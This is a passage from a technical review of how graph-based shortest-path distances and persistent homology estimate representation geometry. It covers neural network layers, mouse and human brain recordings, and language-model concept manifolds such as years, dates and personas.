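At each layer, Naitzat and colleagues joined every point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance by the number of edges on the shortest path. They then connected all points no more than two steps apart, filled in each group of mutually connected points, and computed the Betti numbers of the result. They chose the number of neighbours and the step limit so that the input data gave the correct Betti numbers, and kept both settings for every later layer.

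Naitzat and colleagues used step counts for two reasons. A layer stretches some regions of the data and shrinks others, so a fixed limit on direct distance could be too short in one region and too long in another. Layers with different numbers of units also have no common scale of distance. Counting steps gives every edge the same length in every layer. Alamgir and von Luxburg proved that such counts depend on how densely the points lie. This was an advantage for Naitzat and colleagues, because they wanted to know which points were connected, whatever the spacing.

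Fixing the scale also saved computing time, because persistent homology across many scales takes far longer to compute than Betti numbers at one scale. With fixed settings, persistent homology had to be computed only once per data set, which made it possible to run more than 10,000 analyses.

In nearly all the networks, the Betti numbers of each class fell to those of a single piece without holes. They fell fastest in networks with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, and slowest in networks with hyperbolic tangent (tanh) units, which map their inputs smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. The loops of the linked rings in D-II lasted the longest. In shallower networks, more of the reduction happened in the last layers, and for D-I a three-unit bottleneck caused a large drop in the Betti numbers.

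Naitzat and colleagues also tested four real data sets, including images of handwritten digits. They did not know the true Betti numbers of these data, so they computed them at several scales. When they connected only immediate neighbours, the sum of the Betti numbers for images of the digit 0 in a ReLU network fell from 525 at the input to 199 after one layer and 1 after six. When they connected points up to two steps apart, the sum started at 6. At three steps, it was 1 in every layer, so the sum showed no simplification at that scale.

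This makes the choice of scale important. *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning* (2023) criticises earlier work that reached the same conclusions about falling Betti numbers and ReLU in fully connected networks, because that work depends on a fixed scale. The criticism applies to the three simulated data sets, where Naitzat and colleagues checked the settings only at the input. A setting that gives the right number of holes at the input may give the wrong number after a layer has distorted the data.

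### Joined or only close together

The tanh networks provide a useful check because there are mathematical limits on how most of their layers can change Betti numbers. If a layer's weights do not merge any inputs, a tanh layer keeps distinct points distinct and cannot change the Betti numbers of a closed, bounded set. A layer with 15 inputs and 15 units almost always meets this condition, but the measured Betti numbers still fell across such layers.

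Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall to rounding. A computer stores the tanh of a large input as exactly 1, so different points can end up in the same place. In single precision, a common number format for training networks, this happens only for inputs above about 9. Alternatively, the points may remain distinct but be connected by the graph anyway. In D-I, two discs merge in the graph when a point in one disc is among the 14 nearest neighbours of a point in the other, even if a gap remains between the discs. The layer then changes the measured Betti number by moving the discs closer together without joining them.

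Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, tested this distinction in ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies a single linear map, plus a constant shift, within each one. For a point in one region, Beshkov used linear programming to search another region for a point with exactly the same output. The method glues such points together and counts the holes in the resulting space. It doesn't use distances in the hidden layers, so it cannot count points as merged just because they are crowded together.

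In a simple demonstration, a network mapped a line onto a curve whose ends came close together without touching. Persistent homology with direct distances found a loop, but the gluing method correctly found none. The false loop is the same kind of error as an edge across the gap of the untangled figure eight.

Beshkov repeated the analysis of Naitzat and colleagues with 7,500 to 8,000 points per data set. Graph distances again gave rapidly falling Betti numbers, reproducing the original finding, but with the gluing method the numbers fell much more gradually on all three data sets. Beshkov concludes that the earlier layers had mostly changed the geometry of the data, bringing parts close together before the network merged them.

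The gluing method searches only regions that contain at least one data point, so it can miss places where the network merges inputs, which would make the decline look too slow. It can also match a data point to a point in the right region but outside the data set's true shape, which would make the decline look too fast. The method also requires knowledge of the input's topology and needs much more computation when inputs have many dimensions. These problems leave the exact rate of decline uncertain, but the large difference between the methods gives good reason to doubt that graph distances alone can show when a hole disappears.

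Graph distances can still indicate crowding. If later processing is noisy, two groups of patterns that nearly touch may be as hard to separate as two that overlap. Beshkov also notes that a classifier does not need to remove the holes in each class, as long as a flat boundary separates the classes in the final layer. Geometric changes may therefore matter more for performance than topological ones.

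### What the researchers knew in advance

The tests differ in what the researchers knew. For the figure eights, they knew the whole shape. For the three simulated data sets, they knew the Betti numbers of the input but not those of the hidden layers. For All-CNN-C, they knew which layer each matrix came from but not the manifold distances between the 62 images.

Identification accuracy is weak evidence that graph distances estimate manifold distances. Doubling every entry in every RGDM would not change any identification. If deeper layers cluster images more tightly, the overall length of the paths might be enough to identify the layers, even if the individual distances were wrong.

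The layer test is also easier than most model comparisons because the correct layer is always among the candidates. When researchers compare networks with a brain region, every network is usually wrong in some respect, and they want to find the best approximation. A descriptor that is good at finding an exact counterpart may not be as good at ranking imperfect models.

Networks allow a more direct test because they can process any number of stimuli. A researcher could show a network an object at 62 evenly spaced angles and compute the graph distances among the response patterns. Thousands of intermediate angles would then trace the curve closely enough to measure the manifold distances almost exactly. Comparing the two sets of distances would show how accurate the estimates from 62 stimuli are at each layer, and adding noise to the response patterns would show how quickly the estimates worsen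 as noise increases.

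## Evidence from brain recordings

Brain recordings do not allow such a direct check, because an experimenter can show only a limited number of stimuli and every measured response contains noise. Researchers have therefore asked simpler questions, such as whether a matrix can be used to identify the brain region it came from, or whether the responses to a rotating image form a ring.

### Identifying regions from fMRI

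Lin and Kriegeskorte reanalysed an fMRI experiment in which 24 people viewed 62 coloured images of faces, objects and places. They used eight visual regions, from the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain to the anterior temporal lobe, including areas specialized for faces and for places. As with network layers, they identified each region of a held-out person by matching it to the closest average RGTM from the other 23 people. This gives 192 identifications for each pair of thresholds, and guessing would get 12.5 per cent of them right.

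Accuracy was highest with $l$ at the 40th percentile and $u$ at the 65th. Of the 1,891 distances, these thresholds set about 756 to 0 and 662 to 1, so only a quarter keep graded values. Other settings did almost as well. Topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive RGTMs did not differ significantly (p = 0.434).

The only significant differences were that RGTMs with two low thresholds were less accurate than the topology-sensitive (p = 0.0048), geometry-sensitive (p = 0.0050) and intermediate ones (p = 0.045). Five groups make ten pairwise comparisons, so if these values are uncorrected, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, which only the first two results meet, and only just.

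A p-value of 0.434 means that any difference between the two kinds of matrix was small compared with the variation across resampled people and images. It does not show that the two are equally good. As with network layers, removing information from the RDM did no harm but brought no significant gain. Lin and Kriegeskorte write that their results "do not support" replacing geometrical descriptors with topological ones in RSA in general. They do see a complementary use for topology, because if no model fully explains a region's responses, the model that best predicts the distances may not be the one that best predicts which stimuli are neighbours.

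These brain-recording results do not test graph distances. The brain-region results in the main text are for RGTMs, and Lin and Kriegeskorte give RGDM results in the supplement to their preprint for network layers but not for brain regions.

The thresholds that work best for RGTMs would also work poorly for an RGDM. With $l$ at the 40th percentile, each image would have about 24 zero-weight edges on average. If there were equal numbers of faces, objects and places, only 610 pairs would lie within a category, so at least 146 of the 756 zero-weight edges would join images from different categories. Chains of these edges would probably reduce most graph distances to zero.

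### How a curved loop gets lost

The best evidence for using graph distances on brain recordings comes from mice that viewed rotated images. Their neural responses should form a ring, but persistent homology with direct distances between responses may miss the ring if it is strongly curved.

Suppose 20 neurons respond to an image at angle $\theta$ with the pattern

$$x(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos10\theta,\ \sin10\theta),$$

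where each value is a firing rate relative to that neuron's average. The first two neurons go through one cycle as the image turns once, and the last two go through ten. The patterns form a closed curve that never crosses itself. Every pattern is 3.16 from the origin, but the curve is about 123 long, whereas a flat circle of that radius would have a length of only 20.

With 42 evenly spaced angles, neighbouring patterns are 2.76 apart. All other pairs are between 4.27 and 5.05 apart, whether their angles differ by 17 degrees or by 180. In persistent homology, the true loop appears when the limit on direct distance reaches 2.76. From 4.27 onwards, edges across the curve add 189 false loops, and at 4.58 all the loops fill in at once. The true loop lasts longer than the false ones, but still so briefly that noise could obscure it.

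Graph distances separate the pairs much better. If each pattern connects only to its two nearest neighbours, the graph is a ring of 42 steps, and opposite patterns are 58 apart. The loop still appears at 2.76 but does not fill in until 38.6, and no false loops appear.

This only works if the sample is dense enough to show which patterns are neighbours. With 21 angles instead of 42, every pair of patterns in this example is exactly 4.58 apart, so no method of choosing edges from these distances could recover the ring.

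### Rings in mouse visual cortex

An early analysis applied graph distances to public recordings from several areas of mouse visual cortex, made while gratings drifted in eight directions. According to *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, that analysis often found circles, especially when the gratings' temporal frequency was fixed, but it also found many shapes more complicated than a circle. The follow-up treats the small number of directions as a severe limitation. Even in a perfect ring of eight equal steps, the loop appears at a distance of one step and fills in at three, and this short range makes it hard to distinguish from noise.

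The follow-up used V1 recordings from mice shown images at random angles, usually for 750 milliseconds each. Three to six mice saw each of eight kinds of stimulus, including still gratings, drifting gratings and a picture of Minnie Mouse. The researchers averaged the responses within bins of about 3 degrees, estimated graph distances from a nearest-neighbour graph and applied persistent homology. They found a single significant loop for all the stimuli, except in one low-contrast recording, which had two. Direct distances usually gave three or more loops in the same data, the same kind of error as in the 20-neuron example.

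The graph connected bins without using their angles, so the method did not build the ring into the result. The researchers also tested whether the ring would close after half a turn of the image for orientation-selective neurons. These neurons respond equally to two angles 180 degrees apart, so their population response should go round its ring twice during a full turn. The researchers found this pattern. Direction-selective neurons, which distinguish opposite angles, also formed a ring over the full turn, but it generally failed to close over half a turn.

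A decoder that did not use graph distances supported this interpretation. When the researchers treated angles 180 degrees apart as the same, a linear regression predicted the angle better from the orientation-selective neurons and worse from the other groups.

Untuned neurons mostly produced no loop, as expected, but this is weak evidence because the plotted sample contained only 24 of them, against 3,003 direction-selective neurons. Neurons that respond to directions 90 degrees apart also rarely formed a loop at first, when there were 45 of them, but they formed one in 14 data sets when the researchers instead used the 100 neurons that best fitted that description.

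The researchers then removed neurons and angles to see how much data the method needs. Reliable detection took about 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and more than 60 angles. These numbers apply to a single varying property in one brain area, and a smoother curve or more strongly tuned neurons could reduce them. Still, the fMRI experiment used only 62 images, a number that was barely enough here for rotation alone.

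The mouse results show that graph distances can reveal a loop that direct distances obscure. They do not show that the distances are accurate, because there would still be one loop if the path from 0 to 90 degrees came out twice as long as it should.

In *Zigzag Persistence of Neural Responses to Time-Varying Stimuli*, Gardinazzi, Ansuini and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex to videos. They built a separate shape from the neural activity at each frame, rather than a graph of stimuli, and tracked how its topological features changed over time. This method can describe responses to a changing scene, but it does not give a distance between two stimuli.

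### Comparing brains by their loops

Brown and Farivar apply persistent homology to RDMs and compare the clusters and loops it finds. The method uses direct distances, so it can fail on strongly curved manifolds, but it can detect differences that a correlation between RDMs misses. Unlike an entry-by-entry comparison, it can also compare experiments with different numbers of stimuli, although Brown and Farivar caution that the number affects the result.

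Brown and Farivar's first test used a well-known comparison of the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in humans and monkeys. The data were an average RDM from fMRI in four people and another from electrode recordings in two monkeys, both for the same 92 images. Earlier work with RSA had found the two highly similar, with animate and inanimate objects forming separate groups in both species. Brown and Farivar found significant differences between the species in both clusters and loops (p < 0.001).

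They also drew each graph at the scale where its longest-lasting loop appears. In humans, the graph had one cluster of animate objects and one of inanimate objects, joined by two sparse paths that completed the loop. In monkeys, it had a central cluster of faces, with branches for animal bodies, hands and scenes. RSA does not provide this description because a correlation between two RDMs does not identify which stimuli form a loop.

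Species may not explain the difference, because the human and monkey data came from different kinds of measurement, with different noise. The significance test resampled images but not individuals, so it does not show that other people and monkeys would differ in the same way.

The test is also sensitive to the overall size of the distances because it uses the bottleneck distance, which pairs the features of two data sets and takes the largest mismatch in the scales at which they appear or vanish. If every distance in one RDM were 10 per cent larger, the rank correlation with the original would still be 1, but every loop would appear and vanish at a scale 10 per cent larger. Part of the measured difference could therefore come from the size of the distances rather than their arrangement.

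The two methods gave consistent results when Brown and Farivar compared the human data with six layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. No layer correlated significantly with the human RDM, and every layer differed from it in clusters or loops.

The second test used fMRI recordings from 55 people who watched film clips in 3D. Each representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) contained the distances between a region's activity patterns at 120 moments of a clip, averaged over the viewers. The three areas compared, one early and two later in the visual system, had significantly different loop structures.

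The loops themselves are doubtful. Brown and Farivar computed 20 RDMs and found an average of about 276 loops in each, but only 0.1 per RDM passed a significance threshold. At their 10 per cent threshold, about two of the 20 RDMs could show a loop by chance. They then chose the most persistent significant loop for each area, so the comparison used the most favourable cases. fMRI activity also changes slowly, which links successive moments into chains, and a chain that returns near its starting point can form a loop.

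Even when the response patterns of two brain areas each form a genuine loop, the loops may represent different things, such as orientation in one area and direction of motion in the other. Yoon, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracking the topology of neural manifolds across populations* with a method that uses tables of dissimilarities to match one population's loops to another's.

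### A graph set by the task

Memory research also uses shortest paths, but usually on a graph that describes the experiment, not the neural responses. Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024), in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, recorded from 17 people with epilepsy who had brain electrodes for medical reasons. The main analysis covered 546 neurons in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, two areas involved in memory and navigation.

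Each person saw six images, which the researchers had assigned to the nodes of a graph. The graph is a triangle with three nodes at the corners and three at the midpoints of the sides. Each midpoint node has edges to the two nearest corners and to the other two midpoints. During the exposure phases, one image could follow another only if an edge joined them. No participant reported noticing a graph-like order, and their tasks did not depend on it.

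Tacikowski and colleagues asked whether the neurons' responses to the images came to reflect this graph, with distances between responses following the number of steps between images. After exposure, responses to directly linked images had become more similar, but the pattern was "not strictly geodesic". The opposite inner node and the other two outer nodes are all two steps from any outer node, but the response to an outer node was closer to the response to the opposite inner node than to the responses to the other outer nodes.

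Predicting upcoming images would produce this pattern. If the sequence moves to each linked image with equal probability, it has a 1 in 4 chance of going from a corner to the opposite inner node in exactly two steps. Its chance of reaching a particular other corner in two steps is 1 in 8, because only one of the two possible first steps leads towards that corner. The researchers formalized this idea as a successor template, in which images that tend to occur close together in time have small distances between them.

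Three templates fitted the neural distances better as exposure continued: the successor template, a shortest-path template and a template of straight-line distances within the triangle. The neural distances closely resembled the successor template. However, six images give only 15 distances, and the templates are hard to tell apart. The shortest-path and straight-line templates differ in just three entries, where the shortest-path distance is 2 and the straight-line distance is 1.73.

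This study measures neural distances directly between responses. Its shortest paths, unlike those in an RGDM, run through a graph that the experimenters designed. The result is evidence about how the brain encodes a sequence, but it does not support or undermine the use of graph distances to estimate manifold distances.

### What limits the recordings

It may be impossible to show enough natural images. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* cites an estimate that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 43 dimensions, and describes this as far too low for visual experience in general. Halving the gaps between samples in a 43-dimensional set would take about $2^{43}$, or nine trillion, times as many images. Experiments therefore need to use stimuli that vary in only one or two properties. Navigation is easier to study in this respect because an animal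 that turns its head passes through all the directions in between.

fMRI adds a problem that more images cannot solve. If a voxel averages $N$ neurons whose preferred orientations are random, the part of its response that depends on orientation is smaller than a single neuron's by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. For 10,000 neurons, only about 1 per cent remains. The ring is still present in the average responses, but it may be so small that measurement noise hides it. The loss is smaller where neighbouring neurons prefer similar orientations. A failure to find a ring in fMRI is therefore weak evidence that the neurons do not form one.

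The choice of stimuli also limits what a graph distance can measure. Distances along the ring describe how responses change as an image rotates. If the experimenter adds visual noise to the image instead, the response may move off the ring, and the graph of rotated images has no path to it. The mouse study suggests using direct distances for such changes.

The true manifold distances in a brain recording are unknown. Researchers can split the trials into halves and check whether both give similar graph distances, but this measures only reliability, since the graphs from both halves may contain the same shortcut.

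The mouse recordings could support a stricter test than searching for a loop. Researchers could compute an RGDM for each mouse over the same angles and check whether the mice agree on which parts of the ring are longer, for example those around vertical and horizontal. They would have to compare this with how well the mice agree on the direct distances between neighbouring angles, because those distances alone could show which parts are longer, without shortest paths.

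## Graph distances inside language models

Some concepts in language models have natural distances. For example, 3 March is five days from 8 March, and 1950 is ten years from 1960. A researcher can compute graph distances among a model's response patterns to such inputs and check them against the calendar. For images in a mouse's visual cortex, by contrast, nobody knows in advance how far apart two response patterns should be.

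### Concepts with distances of their own

A language model splits text into tokens (words or word fragments), and each layer produces a response pattern for each token. The pattern reflects many features of the text at once, such as a colour or a year, and researchers often assume that it is a sum of parts, one for each feature present. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask how each part relates to the feature it represents.

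They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For the years of the twentieth century, the values run from 1900 to 1999, and the distance can be the number of years between them. Dates of the year form a circle, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. A feature that is either present or absent has only one value.

Their first hypothesis is that each value of a feature has its own response pattern, which changes continuously with the value. They scale all patterns to length 1. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the patterns have the same topology as the feature, so years form a curve and dates of the year form a loop. The hypothesis does not constrain distances along the curve or loop, so June could take up half of the loop.

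The second hypothesis concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical patterns and falls as the angle between them grows. If $\phi(z)$ is the pattern for the value $z$, and $d$ is the distance between two nearby values $z$ and $z'$, then

$$\cos(\phi(z),\phi(z'))=g(d^2),$$

where $g$ is a smooth function that decreases from its value at zero. The same $g$ must apply everywhere, so a difference of one day must reduce the similarity as much in June as in December. The hypothesis does not restrict the similarity of distant values.

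### Why path lengths recover the concept

If both hypotheses hold, any path $\eta$ through the feature's values and the matching path $\gamma$ through the response patterns have proportional lengths:

$$L(\gamma)=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta).$$

The proof divides the path into short steps. For two patterns of length 1, the squared direct distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. By the second hypothesis, this is close to $-2g'(0)\,d^2$ when $d$ is small. A short step of length $d$ through the concept therefore becomes a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ through the response space. The factor is the same for every step, so it applies to the whole path. Manifold distances therefore equal concept distances up to a choice of unit, and the researcher does not need to know $g$.

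The curve traced by 20 neurons with one to ten cycles per turn of an image satisfies the second hypothesis exactly. If two angles differ by $\Delta$ radians, the cosine similarity of their patterns is the average of $\cos\Delta,\cos2\Delta,\dots,\cos10\Delta$, which is about $1-19.25\,\Delta^2$ for small $\Delta$. The theorem gives a path length of 6.2 per radian for patterns of length 1. Scaling back to the original patterns gives 123 for a full turn, which is the curve's true length. Distances along the curve are proportional to the difference in angle.

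### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and on a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a whole text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They joined each pattern to its $k$ nearest neighbours, using the smallest $k$ that kept the graph connected, and compared the graph distances with concept distances.

| Feature | Model | How they isolated the feature | Concept scale | Correlation |
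|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | sparse autoencoder | log(2019 − year) | 0.99 |
| Dates | OpenAI embeddings | first few principal components | circle of 365 days | 0.97 |
| Colours | OpenAI embeddings | first few principal components | circle of hues | weaker fit |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each response pattern from a few directions in a large dictionary. For the years, the smallest $k$ that connected the graph was 10. Ranking the patterns by their graph distance from the average pattern for 1900 put them in almost perfect chronological order (Spearman correlation above 0.99, Kendall correlation 0.97).

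Graph distances were not proportional to the number of years between two patterns, because recent years lay further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and the relationship became nearly linear. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910.

Dates fitted the circular calendar that the researchers had proposed at the start. The cosine similarity of distant dates did not follow the calendar, but this is consistent with the second hypothesis, which covers only nearby values. The researchers took colour names from a public survey and removed pale and very bright colours, names of fruits and gemstones, and some other outliers. They call the match between graph distances and the circle of hues only weakly plausible.

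### How much the researchers' choices matter

Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed. This weakens the result because some scale always fits a single curve. For example, labeling each year with its measured position along the curve would give a perfect correlation. The evidence for the logarithmic scale is therefore its simple formula and the fact that the researchers took 2019 from the model's release date.

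A correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If manifold distances followed log(2019 − year) exactly, they would still have a correlation of 0.93 with the plain number of years, because both increase as two years move apart. They would have a correlation of 0.99 with the same formula using 2050 instead of 2019. The result supports a scale that compresses the distant past, but it is weak evidence for 2019 in particular. The order of the years is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the scale.

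*The Other Mind* (2025) provides separate support for a logarithmic scale, based on language models' answers rather than a neighbour graph. In the study, 12 models judged how similar pairs of years were. For most of them, the best predictor of their answers was a distance based on the logarithm of the time from a reference year. Some models' reference years were in the recent past, although, according to the paper, other factors affect the exact estimates.

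Researchers can also avoid choosing a scale after seeing the data. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) preregistered its comparisons and tested five distance tables for numbers, including a linear and a logarithmic one. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) scored several candidate shapes for dates and times, including lines, semicircles and circles. Researchers could make similar comparisons with graph distances.

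Modell and colleagues generally needed to project the patterns onto a few principal components, the directions of greatest variation, to match a simple scale. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because these often showed clear structure. For instance, the embedding of "1st March" might also reflect the day number it shares with "1st April", which a circle of 365 days ignores. The correlation of 0.97 for dates therefore describes only a selected part of the representation. The components themselves do not depend on the calendar, but choosing the number that gives the best fit would inflate the correlation.

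Choosing the smallest $k$ that gives a connected graph is safer because it doesn't use concept distances. The graph can still contain shortcut edges, and Modell and colleagues warn that it is "prone to short-circuits causing enormous errors". They add that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand to get reasonable distances.

Pruning edges by hand can make the test circular. An edge between 2 January and 2 July looks wrong to someone who expects the patterns to follow the calendar, and deleting it brings the graph distances closer to the calendar distances. For an unfamiliar concept, the researcher would not know which edges to delete. Pruning without seeing the labels, or with an automatic rule, would make the test fairer.

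Modell's later method, described in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), fits a smooth curve instead of building a neighbour graph. The curve gives a response pattern for every year. Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b using 29,503 songs, films and books with known release dates, half of them set aside for testing. The known dates determine which points on the curve are neighbours, so noise cannot create a shortcut edge. However, large models may require tens of thousands of labelled examples.

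Unlike the tests on GPT-2, this study also gives causal evidence. Modell added points from the fitted curve to the model's activations for 1,400 works and recorded the release years the model gave. This had some success in moving the answers towards the chosen year, so the model uses the curve to some extent.

### Activations compared with outputs

A researcher can compare distances between response patterns with distances between the model's answers instead of using a calendar. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) do this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded its activations in layer 28.

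They measured path lengths along a smooth curve rather than on a graph. They averaged the response patterns of all questions with the same correct answer, reduced the patterns to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline through the averages. The distance between two answers is the length of the curve between them, measured in 150 short steps. The curve joins the letters and ages in their true order, which they supplied. For weekdays and months, they ordered the averages by their angle in the first two components and closed the curve into a loop.

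For each question, the model also assigns a probability to every possible answer. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the difference between two such distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They fitted a second curve through the average output distributions and added up Hellinger distances along it. The table shows how strongly these output distances correlate with two kinds of activation distance.

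| Task | Number of questions | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distance along the curve matches the output distance better than straight-line distance does in every task, but part of this advantage comes from the method. Distance along the curve and output distance are both sums along the same sequence of answers, so both increase with the number of steps. Even if the steps between the 91 ages varied independently on the two curves, with a standard deviation of half the average step, the two sets of distances would have a correlation of about 0.99. Straight-line distance isn't a sum of these steps, so the method doesn't build in the same agreement with the output distance.

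The weekday correlation of 0.99 is also based on less data than a reader might assume. Seven averages give 21 distances, so Wurgaft and colleagues added four interpolated points for each pair of days, 84 in all. Most of the distances in the correlation therefore involve points that the researchers took from fitted curves rather than measured.

The researchers found stronger evidence by replacing the model's activation with successive points on a path from one answer to another. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way. On straight paths, probability often jumped between answers that were not neighbours. Across the four tasks, straight paths moved the outputs 2.6 to 3.0 times as far from the curve of normal outputs as curved paths did, by their measure. The comparison is slightly uneven because the straight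 paths replaced the whole activation, while the curved ones changed only the 64 principal components.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested concepts that the model had to learn from the prompt. They assigned words to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk among them. Distances along a fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with the output distances, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. Each path along the surface followed a straight line in the grid's coordinates. On a bent surface, such a path may be longer than the shortest one, which a graph search would try to find.

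The largest difference was in a video model of a car in a valley, where the correlations were 0.99 and 0.06. The activation curve folds back on itself, so positions at opposite ends of the track have similar activations. In this test, however, the researchers calculated the output distributions from distances between activations, so the two curves would agree to some extent in any case.

### Time spans in seven models

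The same spline method gave much less consistent results for time spans. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts differed only in a time span, with ten spans from one day to 500 years. For each model, they correlated distances along the curve with distances between the time spans, then averaged the correlations over layers. The averages ranged from 0.18 in Qwen3-4B to 0.81 in Gemma2-2B when the prompts named the span, and from 0.40 to 0.88 when the prompts only implied it.

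The low values are surprising, since distances along the same ordered sequence usually correlate well. They could easily arise if the concept distances are in days, because the longest spans would then be far larger than all the others. In a separate analysis, Gupta and Shenk found that each span's position along a single direction in the response space was close to a logarithmic function of its length, with an average $R^2$ above 0.90 in every model.

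Gupta and Shenk also found that intervening along the curve instead of a straight line made little difference to the outputs. The difference was negligible at every layer in 9 of 14 combinations of model and prompt type, and only three combinations favoured the curve. Yet when the prompts named the span, the curves were on average roughly three to six times as long as the straight line between their ends. Much of this bending may be in directions that hardly affect the model's output. If so, the curve's length overstates how much the output changes along it.

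### Comparing one language model with another

Few studies compare graph distances between language models. The theorem of Modell and colleagues implies that if two models satisfy both hypotheses for the same feature and the same concept distances, their manifold distances are proportional, even if one curve bends much more than the other. Correlating the two RGDMs would test this, since a constant factor does not change the correlation.

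The most detailed study of graph distances in several language models is about personas. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) instructed three models to play about 2,000 characters and averaged each character's response patterns over 40 questions. They then built a nearest-neighbour graph for each model, making edges longer in directions where nearby personas vary little.

They tested each distance on sets of three personas, a reference and two candidates, where one candidate behaved much more like the reference than the other did. The table shows how often each distance placed the more similar candidate closer to the reference. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

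| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Graph, plain Euclidean edge lengths | 63.8% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| Isomap | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Graph, locally adjusted edge weights | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

With plain edge lengths, graph distances were only one or two percentage points more accurate than direct distances, and adjusting the weights added about four more. Even the best distance was wrong about a third of the time, although the dissimilar candidate was at least three times as far away in behaviour. The methods ranked in the same order in all three models, but this does not show that two personas far apart in Llama are also far apart in Mistral.

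Other studies build a separate graph for each of several models. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) computes shortest paths in four sentence-embedding models, with $k$ from 10 to 30. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Isomap to emotion representations in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, choosing the $k$ that best preserves neighbourhoods in Isomap's flat embedding. To compare graph distances between models, researchers would need to use the same inputs and preferably the same $k$.

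Comparisons between language models generally use simpler measures than graph distances. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) correlates tables of direct distances and adds a version for comparing models at different geometric scales. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) checks whether sentences have the same nearest neighbours in two models. This compares the edges of two nearest-neighbour graphs but ignores the lengths of longer paths. It is less sensitive than graph distances to a single shortcut, which can shorten many paths but changes the neighbour lists of only one or two sentences.

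The twentieth-century years would make a good test of whether each model's scale depends on its release date. If it does, the distance from 1989 to 1999 should be 4.6 times the distance from 1900 to 1910 in a model from 2019, but only 3.8 times in a model from 2026. A researcher would have to compare these ratios directly, because the correlation between the two models' RGDMs would be close to 1 either way.

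## Distances taken from the network's own function

A researcher who has only a table of distances must infer which response patterns lie next to each other on the representation manifold. With access to the network itself, the researcher can calculate how much the response pattern changes when the input changes slightly, and add up those changes along any path to get its length. This needs no graph, so there are no thresholds to choose and no shortcut edges.

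### Lengths from derivatives

On the half circle of radius 1, the pattern for angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. Its derivative, $(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, has length 1 at every angle, so the pattern moves one unit per radian and the path between the two ends is exactly π long. The best graph on seven patterns gave a length of 3.106. For the 20 neurons whose responses go through one to ten cycles per turn, the squared length of the derivative is $1^2+2^2+\dots+10^2=385$ at every angle. The pattern therefore moves 19.6 units per radian, or 123 in a full turn. The derivatives give this length no matter how few angles the researcher samples, whereas no graph could recover the ring from 21 angles.

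If the input varies in several properties, the derivatives form a table, the Jacobian $J$, with one row per unit and one column per property. The pullback metric is the matrix

$$G=J^\top J.$$

For a small step $v$ in the input, $v^\top Gv$ is the squared length of the resulting step in the layer. Suppose three units respond to two properties with the values $2x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_2$. Then

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

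A step of 0.1 in $x_1$ moves the response pattern by 0.20, the same step in $x_2$ moves it by 0.14, and the two steps together move it by 0.24. This layer is linear, so $G$ is the same for every input. In a nonlinear layer, $G$ varies from point to point, and the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of many short steps, each measured with the local $G$.

Derivatives give the length of a path but do not identify the shortest one. On a curve there are few paths to choose from, but on a surface the researcher has to search for the shortest, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. Two recent methods use the pullback metric without this search.

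### Metric similarity analysis

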